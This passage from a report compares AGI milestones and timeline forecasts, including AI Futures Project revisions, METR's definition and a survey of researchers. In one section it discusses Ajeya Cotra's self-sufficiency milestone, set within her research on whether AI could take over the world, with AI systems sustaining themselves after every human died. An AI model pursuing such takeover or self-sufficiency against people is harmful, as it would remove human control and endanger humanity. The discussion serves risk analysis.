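To forecast the automated coder, the group first extended the trend in METR's time horizons, which required guessing how long a horizon full automation needs. At 80% success, Kokotajlo's median guess was one year and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 125 years, a difference of about seven doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, that difference would delay the milestone by about 31 months. The delay is only 14 months in the group's model because the group assumed that later doublings come faster.

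A commenter on the December 2025 post argued that these requirements might be too high because METR uses basic scaffolds. An AI might need a much shorter horizon to build good scaffolding than to do the whole task without it, since the scaffolding could divide up the work and catch errors early. The commenter was unsure because designing scaffolds for new problems might require long-horizon abilities too. The AI Futures Project replied that METR had since compared its scaffold with others, including Claude Code, and was somewhat more confident in it. The project still accepted that lowering the requirement a little would be reasonable. The forecasts therefore depend on whether the coder may build its own tools, which the definition doesn't specify.

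By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had two further methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The group gives most weight to the speed-up method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would correspond to an automated coder. On these estimates, the gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates.

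### The forecasts and the November revision

The group's forecasts moved earlier throughout 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also moved their medians for TED-AI earlier by about a year and a half.

A larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the group member who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

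The main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which fits 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. Simple extrapolations from several kinds of data put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

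The evidence is weaker than the agreement between methods suggests. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3 times, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of only about 1.23. Some of the extrapolations rely on employees' reports of their own productivity, which may be too optimistic. Lifland and his co-authors considered the matter urgent, so they published quickly, without having established why their model had been wrong.

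The title of their post adds that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all", but the milestone has become easier since *AI 2027*. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* required a superhuman AI researcher to be faster than the best human and cheap enough to run in many copies. That meant matching a team with 30 times as many researchers, each as good as the best and working 30 times as fast. Since December 2025, an AI has only had to match the best researchers' productivity, so it might meet the new definition in 2027 without meeting the old one.

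The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If governments or companies do slow it, nobody will be able to score them.

### METR's definition and Cotra's

METR's working definition in *AGI* requires a system that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, including complicated projects that last months. Its comparison group is clearer than the one in OpenAI's charter, and it sets a minimum for how long the hardest work must take. It excludes physical work, so a system could qualify without building the model Ferrari. METR doesn't specify the machine's budget, its tools or who builds the scaffold. It is also unclear whether "automates" means AI could do the work or already does.

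In January 2026, after rejecting the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was AGI, Ajeya Cotra proposed a completely self-sufficient AI population as a milestone in Planned Obsolescence. She considers this milestone, which does not compare AI with people, harder to dispute. AI systems would reach it if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, power plants and robots already under their control.

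At first the systems might make more copies of themselves just by writing more efficient code. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, manufacture chips, build data centres and replace worn-out power stations. They would also need new science to deal with shortages and threats such as geomagnetic storms. This milestone allows any tools, but the systems have to maintain and replace them. It also removes the problem of deciding who gets credit for scaffolding, since no humans would be alive to repair it.

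The milestone depends on how AI is deployed as well as what it can do. The same AI systems could meet it if they already ran the power plants, but not if people still did. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects companies to automate the whole supply chain within a couple of years of its becoming possible. Anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about the future rather than the definition. But she expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining people are essential.

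Self-sufficiency differs from general intelligence. Bacteria have sustained themselves for billions of years without any intelligence, and no individual person, though generally intelligent, could keep a chip industry going. Cotra chose self-sufficiency as her milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. For that purpose, this threshold is more useful than a comparison with experts. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

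### How wording moved a survey by 69 years

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers about two milestones. The first, high-level machine intelligence, arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labour, arrives when machines could fully automate every occupation. The median dates were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second.

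Forecasting that machines will be able to do every task before they can do every job makes little sense, because "every task" includes the tasks in every job. One possible defence is that a job is more than its tasks, as Steve Newman argued about large software projects, but "every task" ought to include running such a project.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date for full automation to the need for economic deployment. But the survey asked when occupations would become automatable and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A better explanation is that the questions led respondents to think about different things. Before estimating a date for all occupations, they considered particular jobs, including surgeon and one they expected to be among the last to be automated. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests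 that the researchers were not thinking very carefully.

The forecast date also depends on how the question is asked. Some respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a certain year, while others gave the year by which the probability would reach a certain level. According to the RAND review, such differences can shift the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The answers also changed between surveys. The 2023 survey's median date was 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation than the previous year's. The shared direction of these changes is better evidence than either date alone. In early 2026, RAND's review still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one, so these forecasts reflect what researchers thought before most of the progress described in this report.

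### One system and ten milestones

A hypothetical system works only through a computer. After three months of preparation, it can do 96% of remote jobs in the US as well as the top experts, including projects that take a person six months. It stays within the AI Futures Project's computing limits and matches the best human researchers at AI research. It can pass as human for two hours, but it can't control a robot well enough to build a model car. Its training data included hundreds of SAT exams.

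| Milestone | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Fails | It trained on too many SAT exams |
| Metaculus, general | Fails | It can't assemble the car |
| Automated coder | Passes | It can replace the coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Passes | Its research judgment matches the best |
| TED-AI | Passes | It can automate more than 95% of remote jobs |
| Superintelligence | Fails | It only equals the best people |
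| METR's AGI | Passes | It does expert work on long projects |
| High-level machine intelligence | Fails | "Every task" includes physical ones |
| Full automation of labour | Fails | It can't do a plumber's job |
| Self-sufficient population | Fails | People still build and repair its hardware |

The system fails the milestone whose name sounds least demanding but passes one that requires it to match the world's top experts. With better robotics, it would pass Metaculus's harder question but still fail the easier one.

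Suppose that, without the three months of preparation, the AI could do only 60% of the jobs. It would still be a TED-AI, because the TED-AI definition allows the preparation. Whether it met METR's definition would depend on how much preparation METR allows, which its definition doesn't specify.
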